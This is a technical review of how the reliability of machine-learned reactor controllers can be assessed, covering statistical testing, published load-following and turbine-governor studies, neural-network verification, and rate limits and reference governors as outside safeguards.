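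Littlewood and Strigini also argue that how much reliability anyone can claim for software depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. They reject a common reading of their work, that no software can ever be shown to fail less often than one time in 10,000 or 100,000. Other engineers distrust any such numbers and would rather improve the way people build software. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing how to build it still depends on which practices make accidents rarer, which is a question about probability.

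Their 2011 paper puts more weight on the probability of perfection, the chance that a program has no fault that could cause a failure. Careful development is better evidence for this than for any particular failure rate. Conservative Bayesian methods can combine a belief about this probability with test results. The assessor states only the beliefs that seem defensible, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them.

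Suppose an assessor gives a controller a 50% chance of being perfect and commits to nothing more. If the controller is imperfect and has failure rate *q*, then after *n* clean tests the chance that its next adjustment fails is

*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

A very small *q* does little harm, and the tests would almost certainly have exposed a large one. The worst value is in between, at about 1.28/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of failure is therefore at most about one in 10,800, whatever the assessor believed about *q* beforehand. An observer with no earlier opinion would put it at about one in 3,000.

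So the belief in perfection strengthens the conclusion more than tripling the tests would, which is a good reason to be suspicious of that belief. Training reduces a network's average error but gives no particular reason to expect that no large errors remain. An assessor who gave a trained network even odds of being perfect would need some other argument, such as a mathematical proof that its commands stay within limits. ONR's guide also cites a 2013 paper by Littlewood and Povyakalo that uses a conservative method for two software systems backing each other up, and still calls their independence an open question.

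### Learning from the size of errors

Counting failures ignores the size of errors within the limit. With a 5% limit, a controller whose largest error in 3,000 tests was 1.2% and one that had forty errors of 4.9% both have zero failures, but few engineers would trust them equally.

Extreme-value statistics makes use of the near misses. Analysts choose a high threshold, fit a curve to the amounts by which errors exceed it, and extend the curve to the limit. Suppose 60 of 3,000 errors exceed 2%, by 0.5 points on average. If the tail falls off exponentially, the chance of an error above 5% is

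(60/3,000) × e^(−3/0.5) = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. That is a much stronger claim than 3,000 clean tests can support by counting alone. But a somewhat heavier tail with the same average gives about one in 5,000, and 60 errors are too few to distinguish reliably between the two.

The method also works only if large errors are continuous with smaller ones. Controller B does not meet this condition, because its errors are either 0.5% or 12%. No curve fitted to its errors would predict the 12% errors until a test had produced one. A network that performs well except in one small region of plant conditions has the same kind of tail.

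Conditional value at risk is the average of a chosen share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. In 100 adjustments, controller B's five largest errors are 12%, 12%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.5%, which average 5.1%. Controller A, which always misses by 1%, scores 1%, so A is better on this measure even though B has the lower mean error. If B's two large errors were 50% instead of 12%, its score would rise to 20.3%, while a count of failures would stay at two. But the score's accuracy depends on the sample of bad outcomes, which is only three results when the score averages the worst 0.1% of 3,000 tests.

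Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one, without assuming that errors follow a particular curve. If each of 999 test errors and one future error is equally likely to be the largest, the future error has a 99.9% chance of being no larger than the worst test error. This takes only about a third as many tests as the 2,995 in the table because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all possible sets of tests and all plant conditions, so the chance could be much lower with old fuel. The guarantee also fails if operation drifts away from the test conditions.

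Some newer methods allow for drift. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust a system's caution after every result. They prove that, if the losses are bounded, the conditional value at risk of the losses so far stays below a target plus a margin, however conditions change. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of results, so halving it takes four times as many results.

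Chen and colleagues apply the method to investment portfolios and to harmful text from language models, where a system can often survive an early loss and learn from it. A reactor owner would find such a loss harder to accept, because the method becomes more cautious only after a bad result. The method would also keep changing the controller's behaviour after approval.

### Conditions missing from the data

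Two controllers can give identical commands whenever the temperature sensors work, yet when a sensor fails, one holds the rods still and the other withdraws them. If no test includes a failed sensor, extreme-value statistics, conditional value at risk and conformal prediction will all give both controllers the same score, however many tests are run. To tell the controllers apart, engineers have to include the fault in a test or find an argument that doesn't depend on test results.

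They can at least try to detect when the plant has moved outside the training data. *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions used in nuclear power plant instrumentation*, a journal paper funded by the US Department of Energy, cites earlier work on judging predictions one at a time and on estimating how densely data fill a region. A density check compares the present readings with the training examples and raises a flag when few examples lie nearby.

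Every reading can be within its usual range while the combination is new, so checking each reading separately isn't enough. Ten readings, each divided into ten bands, give ten billion combinations. The 80,000 examples that Beja-Battais and colleagues first recorded could cover at most one in 125,000 of them. Physics rules out most combinations, such as high power with cold fuel, so the examples cover a larger share of those that can occur, but that share can't be calculated from the number of examples alone.

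A flag also doesn't measure the error, because the network may do well in a condition absent from its training data, or badly in one that closely resembles that data. The flag is most useful as a reason to hand control to a conventional controller or an operator before anyone knows whether the network's next command would be wrong.

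## What simulated load following and fixed stress tests have shown

Lee and colleagues point out that most studies of learned reactor controllers report either a training error or how closely the controller followed its target in a single run. Beja-Battais and colleagues ran a test closer to what a regulator would want. They ran their networks through 1,000 simulated 48-hour periods, about five and a half years of operation in total, and counted the feasible runs, those in which the axial offset stayed within 5 points of its reference throughout.

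Each network takes 52 numbers as input and outputs boron or dilution commands for the next half hour. Some inputs change slowly (boron, and the iodine and xenon at six heights in the core). Others settle within about a second, such as power at the same six heights and rod position. The remaining 30 give the demand for that half hour.

The researchers compared four designs. The first, a "mixed" network, combines all 52 numbers starting in its first layer, and the second is a mixed network twice the size. The third, a "separated" network, processes the slow numbers, the fast numbers and the demand separately before combining them. The fourth is a separated network trained with a penalty that discourages its internal signals from duplicating each other.

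| Network | Average gap from the expert's commands | Feasible runs, network alone | Failed runs a year at that rate | Feasible runs, network as first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.80% | 94.1% | about 11 | 100% |
| Mixed, double size | 0.98% | 92.2% | about 14 | 99.6% |
| Separated | 0.78% | 97.8% | about 4 | 100% |
| Separated, with penalty | 0.68% | 95.3% | about 9 | 100% |
| Expert (model predictive control) | 0 | 100% | 0 | does not apply |

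The yearly figures assume that a plant follows this kind of demand all year. Under that assumption, even the best network would leave the band about once every three months, and the plant might have to reduce power each time.

The researchers don't give the size of the breaches. They write that most were relatively small and that the important thing is whether a run stays within the limits. A regulator would probably agree, but an operator would want to know whether the worst breach was 5.1 points or 12.

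### Whether a better average means fewer breaches

An owner who chose by average accuracy would have picked the separated network with the penalty, which copied the expert most closely, with an average gap of 0.68%, but failed in 47 runs. The plain separated network had an average gap of 0.78% and failed in 22 runs, less than half as many.

With 1,000 runs for each network, that difference is too large to be due to chance in the choice of runs, but it could still be due to chance in training. To check this, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, trained each design 20 times and tested every network on 500 runs.

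The reversal disappeared, and the plain separated networks were now both closest to the expert (0.70%) and most often feasible (97.4%), compared with 0.75% and 97.0% for those with the penalty. The feasible share of the penalty design varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so a single network at 95.3% is not unusual.

The original result was therefore about two particular networks and is weak evidence about the two designs. But a plant would run one particular network, and its owner couldn't have told from the average gap that it was a bad one. Average accuracy is somewhat informative, since the separated designs beat the mixed ones on both accuracy and breaches, but it isn't a reliable guide. Doubling the size of the mixed network cut its average gap to the expert from 0.99% to 0.88% without making breaches any rarer (94.2% of runs were feasible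 at the smaller size and 93.6% at the larger).

Training one of these networks takes less than ten minutes, so a developer could train 20 and keep the one with the fewest failures. The developer would then have to test that network on new runs, because its low failure count would probably be partly due to luck.

### Demand that changes at short notice

Beja-Battais and colleagues show one failed run in detail. About 15 hours in, while the plant is raising power, grid demand suddenly drops. The expert handles the change, but with the separated network the axial offset falls more than 5 points below its reference.

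This is probably hard because boron takes time to act. The rods that go in when demand falls push power towards the bottom of the core. Adding boron would let them come back out, but it has to mix in the injection circuit and then in the main cooling water before it has its full effect. A controller that was diluting boron a few minutes earlier to help raise power has to reverse that dilution by the same slow route.

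Those 1,000 runs all came from the random generator that had also produced the training data. For the follow-up, Beja-Battais and colleagues changed the generator so that demand reverses abruptly in the middle of a power change. The controller still receives the plan 30 minutes ahead, but the plan can reverse within that time. They tested the same networks on 175 such runs without retraining. They also tried each network with a check that called in the expert when a command looked unsafe.

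| Network (average of 20 trainings) | Ordinary demand, alone | Ordinary demand, with check | Late reversals, alone | Late reversals, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 94.2% | 99.8% | 10.2% | 98.7% |
| Mixed, double size | 93.6% | 99.8% | 11.8% | 98.7% |
| Separated | 97.4% | 99.9% | 24.8% | 98.6% |
| Separated, with penalty | 97.0% | 99.9% | 25.6% | 98.5% |

The separated network failed in about one in 40 ordinary runs, but in three out of four runs with late reversals, where the grid operator had planned one change and then decided on the opposite. No number of additional ordinary runs would have revealed this. The researchers describe such reversals as a real situation and conclude that no network should run alone under these conditions.

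The expert would score 100% in every column of that table because the researchers kept only the demand profiles that it could follow within the limit. Real demand will include profiles that it can't. The researchers therefore also tested 500 aggressive profiles on which even the expert exceeds the limit, and compared the size of the violations. When the networks acted alone on these profiles, the separated networks' violations were about 20% larger than the expert's, and the mixed networks' were 34 to 44% larger. On late reversals that the expert could not follow either, the networks' violations were 10 to 24 times as large as the expert's. With the check, every design did about as well as the expert.

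### Keeping the optimiser in the loop

The networks are much safer when they assist the predictive controller by supplying its first guess. Normally that guess is the controller's previous answer, shifted forward in time with the last command repeated. When Beja-Battais and colleagues used the network's output instead, three of the four designs had no failures in 1,000 runs.

The computing time for 48 hours of operation fell from 348 seconds to between 286 and 294, a reduction the researchers put at about 15%. They found the largest reductions after last-minute changes in demand, when the previous solution is a poor starting point. The network's guess is therefore most useful when its commands, used alone, are most likely to fail.

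The double-size mixed network still had four failed runs when used as a first guess, although the expert on its own had none. The researchers write that the solver, rather than the network, certifies that the commands respect the limit. But the solver stops after at most 30 iterations and can return an answer that is only the best one nearby, so a bad first guess can probably still do harm. For the designs that had no failures, the 1,000 runs rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3%, or roughly one failed run every two years.

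The check in the follow-up saves much more time. Before each command reaches the plant, a quick simulation predicts the next 30 minutes. If the axial offset stays within its limit, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the optimiser takes over. Under ordinary demand, this simple safety filter rejected about 1.6% of commands, and the whole arrangement ran 6.8 times as fast as the expert. With late reversals, it rejected about 3.1%, and the arrangement ran 4.8 times as fast.

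The rejection rate was almost the same for all four designs, even though the best was about 30% closer to the expert than the worst. Beja-Battais and colleagues take this as a sign that a few hard situations cause the rejections, whichever network is used. A few runs failed despite the check because it covers only the next 30 minutes, so a command can pass and still leave the plant in a state where nothing can prevent a later breach.

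These savings are averages, but a plant's computer has to be fast enough for the slowest decision. The expert takes about a second on average but up to a minute in some conditions. A command that the check rejects still goes to the optimiser, so the longest decision may take as long as before, plus the time for the check. A better first guess might shorten the longest searches, since it helps most after abrupt changes, but the researchers report only average times. The delay hardly matters on a workstation, because each command lasts ten minutes, but it could matter on the slower computers that plants install.

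More seriously, the check, the expert and the simulated plant all appear to use the same equations. The networks also receive exact xenon levels at six heights, which a real plant would have to estimate. The check and the tests could therefore both miss an error in the model's xenon levels. The researchers acknowledge that the check depends on an accurate model. Their simulator and code are proprietary, so an independent team would need its own simulator.

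### Eight fixed stress tests for a turbine governor

Late reversals exposed a weakness that rarely showed up in 1,000 ordinary runs, which is a good argument for choosing severe tests on purpose. Ibrahim and Lim (2025) built a method around that idea in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*. They fix a set of scenarios and pass-or-fail limits in advance, run each controller once through each scenario, and disqualify any controller that breaks a limit. They also log every command so that a regulator can replay the run.

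Ibrahim and Lim compared a turbine governor trained by reinforcement learning, over 15 million simulated steps, with two conventional ones, a PID loop and a fuzzy-logic controller, which applies graded if-then rules. They complain that most earlier studies compared a learned controller with a default PID loop or with nothing. They therefore used an automatic search to tune both conventional governors on a fixed catalogue of scenarios, which makes their comparison fairer than most.

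| Limit | Required value | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Time in an unsafe state | Zero | Every moment of the run |
| Turbine speed above normal | At most 5% | The single largest value |
| Severity score | At most 1.00 | Mostly totals over the run, such as accumulated frequency error |
| Load-following index | At least 0.90 | The average error in electrical output |
| Overall score | At least 0.90 | An average over the eight scenarios |

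Three of these five limits are based on averages or totals, so a controller can meet them despite a large but brief error. The load-following index is 1 minus the average output error divided by 25 megawatts. Suppose a governor on the simulated 600-megawatt plant has no output error except during six seconds of a ten-minute run, when the error is 150 megawatts. Its average error is 1.5 megawatts and its index is 0.94, which passes. None of the other limits applies directly to output errors.

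**The plant model.** The governor moves the valve that admits steam to the turbine but does not control rods or boron. In a real pressurized water reactor, moving that valve would still change the reactor's power, but the published equations omit this. They set the effect of temperature on reactivity to zero and add no external reactivity, so the reactor produces the same heat whatever the valve's position. The turbine's output depends only on the valve's position, after a short delay, as if the steam supply were unlimited.

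One of the unsafe states is a fuel temperature above 1,500 °C. In these equations no command from the governor can heat the fuel, so none of the three governors could fail for that reason.

The grid model is just as simple. Ibrahim and Lim use an "infinite bus", an idealised grid so large that no single plant can affect its frequency. With a true infinite bus, every governor would see the same frequency, but they report a slightly different minimum frequency for each. Ibrahim's slides on the same work, *Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, describe a grid that responds to the plant and a reactor with temperature feedback. The simulator may therefore contain more than the article's equations, and an auditor would have to settle whether it does before replaying anything.

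The scenarios include a steady load, gradual and sudden load increases, noisy sensors, drifting plant parameters, a series of grid faults, and a combination of these. The reference load change is 4% of the plant's output, or 24 megawatts, which is less than a tenth of the daily cycle that European utilities want. Every run lasts ten minutes, but xenon takes hours to build up. The runs test how a governor reacts to grid disturbances and provide almost no evidence about following load with a reactor core.

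### Which limits the governors broke

Ibrahim and Lim report that the learned governor stayed within every limit and that both conventional governors failed in some of the hardest scenarios. They mark the failures on a chart but don't state in the text which limit each governor broke. Ibrahim reports on the slides that the fuzzy controller failed three of the eight scenarios and that the PID loop got noticeably worse with noisy sensors and a grid fault, but doesn't mention the PID loop failing outright.

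Other parts of the article are hard to reconcile with this. In a supplementary check, Ibrahim and Lim describe the pass-or-fail outcomes as uniform across the three governors. Under their scoring formula, a governor that passed every limit in a scenario would score at least 0.535. The conventional governors averaged about 0.25 at 80% power and less at full power, so they can't have passed every limit in every scenario.

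In the same check, the learned governor averaged about 0.95 at full power but only 0.78 at 80% power. The required overall score is 0.90, so it fails at 80% power, although Ibrahim and Lim report that it passed at both levels.

The frequency limit was also very loose. It was set at 49 hertz, which would make more sense on a 50-hertz grid than on the simulated 60-hertz one. The median lowest frequency was between 58.90 and 58.97 hertz for all three governors, nearly 10 hertz above the limit. At full power, the learned governor's median was 0.007 hertz higher than the others'. The slides give a much tighter limit of half a hertz either side of normal, which all three governors would have failed in at least half of their runs.

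These problems come from one application of the method, and a more careful team could avoid them. The logs and fixed scenarios make such mistakes easier to find. But the problems show that the reliability of a deterministic test depends on its limits and the model behind it.

### Whether a repeatable pass is proof

Ibrahim and Lim argue that licensing lacks a test protocol that can demonstrate safety "beyond any statistical doubt", and they propose single deterministic runs as that protocol. Their runs contain no random disturbances, so the outcome of each run is certain, and anyone with the files can reproduce it.

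In the sudden-increase scenario, demand holds steady at 600 megawatts for one minute, then rises by 24. A pass doesn't show what the governor would do if demand rose by 40 megawatts, or if the valve stuck halfway. Ibrahim and Lim list sticking valves among the faults they still have to test. Repeating the scenario would add no information, because every run would give the same result.

Ibrahim and Lim meant the eight scenarios to be harder than normal operation, so they aren't a random sample of what the plant will meet. If they were, eight passes would rule out only failure rates above 31%, at 95% confidence. Passing them would be stronger evidence than passing thousands of ordinary runs if they were the hardest conditions the plant could meet, but the article doesn't show that they are.

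A program could get closer by searching for failures, varying the size, timing and order of the disturbances. Ibrahim and Lim cite research that does this for self-driving cars, and they plan to add wider sweeps of plant parameters. Their present scenarios are "adversarial" only in that they are difficult, since the method does not adapt them to the weak points of a particular governor.

Much of the test also repeated conditions from the learned governor's training, which progressed through steady load, gradual increases, sensor noise, drifting parameters and the series of faults. Only the combined scenario was reserved for the final test. The training software scored the governor at regular intervals and saved the version with the best average. If that version was the one released, the test had already influenced its selection. The conventional governors had a similar advantage, so the comparison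 may still be fair, but a pass is weaker evidence about performance in conditions that were not used to develop the governors.

The supplementary check doesn't fill the gap. Ibrahim and Lim repeated the eight scenarios with three random seeds and calculated 95% intervals from the 24 results. With the governor and the disturbances both fixed, changing the seed has little effect, so the intervals mostly reflect how much the scenarios differ.

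Still, two of the method's rules are worth keeping. The limits are set before testing, and a single breach disqualifies a controller. A developer could apply both rules to thousands of sampled runs instead of only eight, and keep the fixed scenarios for events too rare to turn up in a sample.

### Average and largest errors in a microreactor

*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025), a University of Michigan study, reports averages in full but maximum errors only briefly, and its results show why both are needed. The study simulated the Holos-Quad, a gas-cooled design that produces 22 megawatts of heat. Eight rotating drums around the core adjust its power. Each drum has neutron-absorbing material on one side, and turning that side inwards lowers the power.

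Every controller was trained on the same 200 seconds of operation, in which power falls from 100% to 55% and then rises to 80%. Each training run ended early if the error passed 5% of full power. This speeds up learning, but it gave the controllers no training in recovering from large errors.

Three tests followed. One was another 200-second profile with steeper changes, one went down to 30% power, and one lasted 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours), long enough for xenon to affect reactivity. The table gives the mean error in percent of full power.

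| Controller | Steeper changes | Low power | Long test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.0064 |
| One network, all drums turning together | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| One network, eight separate commands | 0.13 | 0.21 | 2.22 |
| The same, with a penalty for uneven drums | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| One shared network run separately for each drum | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Tunkle and colleagues tabulate the mean error, the total error and the amount of drum movement, but not the maximum error. The largest errors appear only in their graphs and in a few remarks. For example, they note that the PID loop's error exceeded 2% at one sharp turn in the low-power test.

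On the long test, the PID loop's mean error was about 40 times smaller than that of the network that turned all the drums together. But the largest single error in that comparison also belonged to the PID loop. It was almost perfect on the long flat stretches, which dominate the average, and worse at sudden changes. The network drifted a little all the time and, according to the researchers, never missed by more than 1%. A tolerance band somewhere between the two maximum errors would pass the network and fail the PID loop, so in this case it is the learned controller that looks worse on average than it should. (The researchers support the 1% figure by citing 0.26%, which is the mean, so a reader has to check it on the graph.)

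The network with the penalty had a mean error of only 0.68% on the long test, but it appears to have run for just 26 of the 333 minutes. Dividing its total error by its mean error gives a run of about 1,555 seconds. In testing, the simulation stops early only if power passes 110%, so if both published figures are right, this controller drove the reactor through a hard limit. The researchers do write that it failed quickly over longer periods, but the mean error alone doesn't show this.

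The network that commanded each drum separately had the lowest averages on both short tests. It achieved them partly by turning some drums in while turning others out, and on the test with steeper changes it moved the drums about two and a half times as far as the PID loop did. The simulation treats the core as a single point, so opposite movements cancel. Tunkle and colleagues point out that in a real core they would distort the power distribution. On the long test, several drums reached the end of their travel, leaving the network few to control the power with.

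The learned controllers also handled noise better than the PID loop. The researchers added random errors to the power reading, with a standard deviation of up to 5% of full power, and ran each controller 50 times at every noise level. The learned controllers had lower total errors and moved the drums less. This may be partly because the researchers tuned the PID loop without noise. The tuned loop responds strongly to how fast the error is changing, which noise exaggerates. They note that a real controller would probably filter its readings first. They report averages and standard deviations for these runs but again no maxima, and 50 runs would be too few for the 95/95 criterion even if none had broken a limit.

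Tunkle and colleagues expect that training on the long profile would have improved the long-term results, but they wanted to see whether a network trained on 200 seconds could handle five hours. That was reasonable for research, but a company applying for a licence should train on the full range of conditions it expects. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025), a news summary of the work, adds that the technique needs extensive validation in more complex and realistic conditions before anyone uses it on a reactor.

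## How worst-case errors can be bounded by proof or by limits outside the network

A controller that passes many simulated runs may still do worse on the next one. Engineers can bound the worst case without relying on samples in two ways. They can analyse the network and prove that no input within a given range produces a bad command, or they can surround the network with limits that hold whatever it commands. Both bounds depend on assumptions that need to be checked.

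### Proving a bound on the network's output

A network is a chain of simple operations, so engineers can pass a whole range of inputs through it instead of one value at a time. Take a very small network with two readings, x₁ and x₂, that computes the command

u = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.5·x₁

Suppose both readings lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval propagation works out the range of each piece in turn:

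- x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
- 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 0.4.
- −0.5·x₁ lies between −0.55 and −0.45.
- Adding the last two ranges puts u between −0.55 and −0.05.

The true range is −0.55 to −0.15. The calculated bound is safe because it contains every command the network can give, but it is loose because u could reach −0.05 only if x₁ were 1.1 in one term and 0.9 in the other. The calculation proves that u stays below zero. It doesn't prove that u stays below −0.1, although this is true, so a network can meet a requirement even when the proof fails.

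Splitting the range of x₁ in half and repeating the calculation for each half lowers the upper bound from −0.05 to −0.10, and using four pieces lowers it to −0.125. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the 52 inputs in Beja-Battais and colleagues' load-following networks would give about 4.5 million billion pieces.

Bounding max(0, z) with straight lines takes less computation than splitting. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) never exceeds 0.5z + 0.1. Replacing the max with this line gives u ≤ 0.5·x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, where x₁ appears only once. The largest value of this bound is −0.15, which is also the true maximum of u. In a bigger network, every unit needs its own lines, and the gaps between the lines and the units' actual outputs add up, so the best tools combine lines with splitting.

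In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best of 13 verification tools settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The largest network had 138 million weights, although some of its cases changed only a single pixel of an image. Another set of cases uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs, which are closer to a power controller. Some of those proofs originally took days, and the competition now allows about two minutes for each.

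The language model that Lee and colleagues trained to write rod commands would be hard to verify, because it has 360 million weights and builds each command piece by piece. For one set of competition cases, the contributors shrank transformers (the family that includes most language models) to fewer than 80,000 weights because larger ones are hard to verify.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One did so 955 times, and the winner did so once. An owner should therefore run at least two unrelated tools. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the plant's computer rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that when a case is very close to the limit, its result can depend on the details of how the network runs. Engineers can deal with this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

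### Following the network and the plant together

A bound on one command doesn't limit the reactor's power, because a command that is harmless once may do harm if the controller repeats it for an hour. Reachability analysis accounts for repeated commands. It starts from a range of plant states, calculates every command the network could give in that range, and uses the plant's equations to find every state that could follow. It then repeats these steps for each later decision. If none of the resulting ranges reaches a limit, no run from those starting states can cross one during the period covered.

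The looseness now builds up at every step. Suppose power is off target by an error *e* of at most 1%, and at each step the controller removes half of it, so that *u* = −0.5*e* and the new error is *e* + *u*. After ten steps, the real error is below 0.001%. Plain interval arithmetic treats *e* and *u* as unrelated, so it adds their maximum sizes, 1% and 0.5%, and gives a bound of 1.5% after the first step. After ten steps its bound is about 58%, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

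Current tools avoid much of this by keeping formulas that relate the command to the state. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) also divides the starting range into smaller boxes and bounds the network separately in each. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) adds a backward calculation that finds starting states guaranteed to lead to a chosen target. Reactor operators could use this to determine when it is safe to switch on a learned controller.

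A control loop that contains a neural network is much harder to verify than the network alone. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe four tools tried on 12 benchmarks, whose networks have at most about 1,000 units. The table compares the largest values from any of those benchmarks with the values for the load-following task that Beja-Battais and colleagues simulated.

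| | Largest among the 12 benchmarks | Load-following task |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the network | 12 | 52 |
| Time covered | 40 seconds | 48 hours |
| Decisions in that time | 500 | 288, at one every ten minutes |

The number of decisions is within the range of the benchmarks, since a reactor changes slowly and its controller acts seldom. But even the benchmarks are hard for the tools to verify. The 500-decision benchmark is a pole balanced on a cart, and the only proof reported for it covers starting ranges cut to 40% of their full size. The 40-second benchmark, a spacecraft docking, remains unsolved, although the simulated runs look stable. For a small four-rotor aircraft, one tool finished its proof in about half a minute, another needed nearly an hour and 1,024 boxes, and a third couldn't complete it.

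None of the 12 benchmarks models a reactor. A reactor model would add xenon, iodine and a demand schedule that could take almost any shape. A developer might do better to start with a smaller claim, for example that the axial offset can't leave its band within the next half hour if it is now within 3 points of its reference.

The way a network is trained can make the proof easier. Sasaki and colleagues compare two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle, an ordinary one and one trained on ranges of states instead of single points. The same verification tool needed 412 seconds for the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on ranges.

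*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses verification to certify an upper bound on the worst violation of a power grid's limits by networks that choose generator settings. Such a bound is useful even when it isn't zero. A reactor operator who knew that the axial offset could never pass 5.2 points would be in a better position than one who knew only that 2% of runs break the 5-point limit. According to the same paper, exact methods mostly suit networks of moderate size with linear limits.

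### Limits on range and rate

Engineers can also restrict the network's inputs and outputs without proving anything about the network itself. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, calls this confinement and argues that the safety claim can then rest on traditional equipment around the AI. Confinement also helps with proof. If a simple circuit clips both readings in the small example to between 0.9 and 1.1, the bound on u holds whatever the sensors send.

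A rate limit is the easiest to work out. Suppose separate equipment lets the controller change power by no more than 0.5% of full power per minute, and an alarm or an operator detects a wrong command and stops it within ten minutes. The largest change the controller can command in that time is

0.5% per minute × 10 minutes = 5%

This figure would hold even if the network issued commands at random. It assumes that detection takes ten minutes; if detection takes twenty, the cap is 10%.

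Limiting how fast power can change makes the reactor less flexible. At 0.5% per minute, going from full power to half takes 100 minutes, whereas European utilities want to do it in 10 to 17. At 5% per minute, the error stays within the 5% cap only if a person or a monitoring system detects it within one minute. For large changes, it might be better for an operator to approve a schedule, a conventional controller to follow it at full speed, and the network to adjust the target by no more than 2% either way. The network's contribution would then be limited even if nobody noticed a fault.

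A rate limit should usually let power fall faster than it can rise. When the turbine stops suddenly, reactor power has to drop quickly, and a limiter that slowed the drop would do harm.

The 5% bound covers only changes the controller commands. For hours after a power increase, falling xenon adds reactivity, so power or coolant temperature rises if the rods stay where they are. Colder water returning from the steam side can also raise power. If these effects could add 0.2% per minute, the largest change in ten minutes would be 7%. Holding the rods still may therefore also be unsafe, because a limiter that freezes them after a fault could let a xenon oscillation grow.

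### Safety filters and reference governors

A safety filter can do better than a fixed limit by predicting what each command would lead to, as in the half-hour check that called in an optimiser when a network's command looked unsafe. A reference governor applies the same idea to the target instead of the command. It sits above an ordinary controller, receives the requested target *r*, and passes on an admitted target

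*v* = *v*₀ + κ(*r* − *v*₀)

where *v*₀ is the target it admitted last time and κ is a number from 0 to 1. At every step the governor picks the largest κ for which its model predicts that no limit will be broken if the new target then stays fixed. If power is at 100%, the request is 60%, and the model predicts trouble below 65%, κ is 0.875 and the plant goes to 65%.

The governor can always fall back on the old target, because it admitted that target only after predicting that the plant could hold it without breaking a limit. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) uses this fallback to prove that every limit holds at every later step if the plant starts in an admissible state and the error in estimating its state stays within the assumed range. The proof doesn't depend on the source of the request, which could be a network. Holding the target fixed is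 also much safer than holding the rods fixed, because the ordinary control loop beneath the governor keeps moving the rods to offset xenon.

Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, tested a governor on a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The requested change was a reduction in power from 100% to 60% at 5% per minute. Without a governor, the temperature at one inlet of the heat exchanger would have fallen by about 2.2 °C, so the researchers set a limit that allowed a smaller drop. The governor stopped the power reduction after 347 seconds, well before the temperature reached the limit, because temperature lags behind power. At 700 seconds they relaxed the limit by a quarter of a degree, and the governor let power fall further.

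Limits like these protect equipment from wear, and Dave and colleagues write that the governor does not replace the protection system. Their simulation leaves xenon out of the reactivity balance and covers about half an hour, so it doesn't show how a governor would handle the slow changes that make load following difficult.

A plain governor applies the same κ to every target, so if the controller sets targets for both power and a pump, and only the pump target is unsafe, the governor holds both back. *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (2022) uses a simulated salt loop to demonstrate a variant that adjusts the targets separately, but this requires solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

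*GURU* (2026) describes a more elaborate gate for a reactor whose power depends on rotating drums. The gate would reject any drum command whose predicted reactivity or fuel temperature was over its limit. Other checks would block action on unfamiliar readings or very uncertain predictions and hand control to a validated fallback. The paper proposes this design for reactors but reports no reactor results for it. The measured benefit of the rule checks comes from aerodynamics, where computer-generated grids properly captured 98% of a surface with the checks on and 85% with them off.

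### What a filter depends on

A governor's proof depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, simulated a similar salt-cooled reactor in which a program trained by reinforcement learning sets the power target and schedules pump maintenance. A governor checks the target against two pump flows and a temperature limit of 890 kelvin. In one demonstration, the governor lowered the target, but its fast model slightly underestimated how the temperature would respond. When the researchers ran the lowered target through the detailed simulator, the temperature exceeded the limit.

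A margin would have prevented this. If engineers know that the fast model is never wrong by more than 3 kelvin, they can set the governor's limit to 887. Finding that error bound requires tests against a better simulator or a real plant, so engineers must again rely on sampling, though for a simpler question than whether a network ever errs. The model may also be fitted to data. Dave and colleagues fitted theirs to 22 simulated runs, but it is linear and has only 13 quantities, so an engineer can at least inspect it.

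A filter whose power reading is 3 points too low will let the reactor go 3 points past its limit. A network that uses the same reading will make the same mistake at the same time, so the filter needs its own instruments. In the salt-cooled reactor, noise could put temperature readings off by half a degree, nearly a quarter of the swing the governor was meant to limit. The governor therefore kept power higher than it had with perfect readings, and the researchers found that relying only on raw sensor readings would severely shrink the permitted region.

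The software for a rate limiter is a few lines of code that a reviewer can read, while a governor contains a plant model and a program that estimates quantities nobody can measure, such as the sources of delayed neutrons. An owner who relies on either filter to justify a lower software class for the network has to expect stricter scrutiny of that filter. Dave and colleagues also let operators bypass the governor at any time. This is sensible because the governor may be wrong, but none of its bounds apply while it is bypassed.

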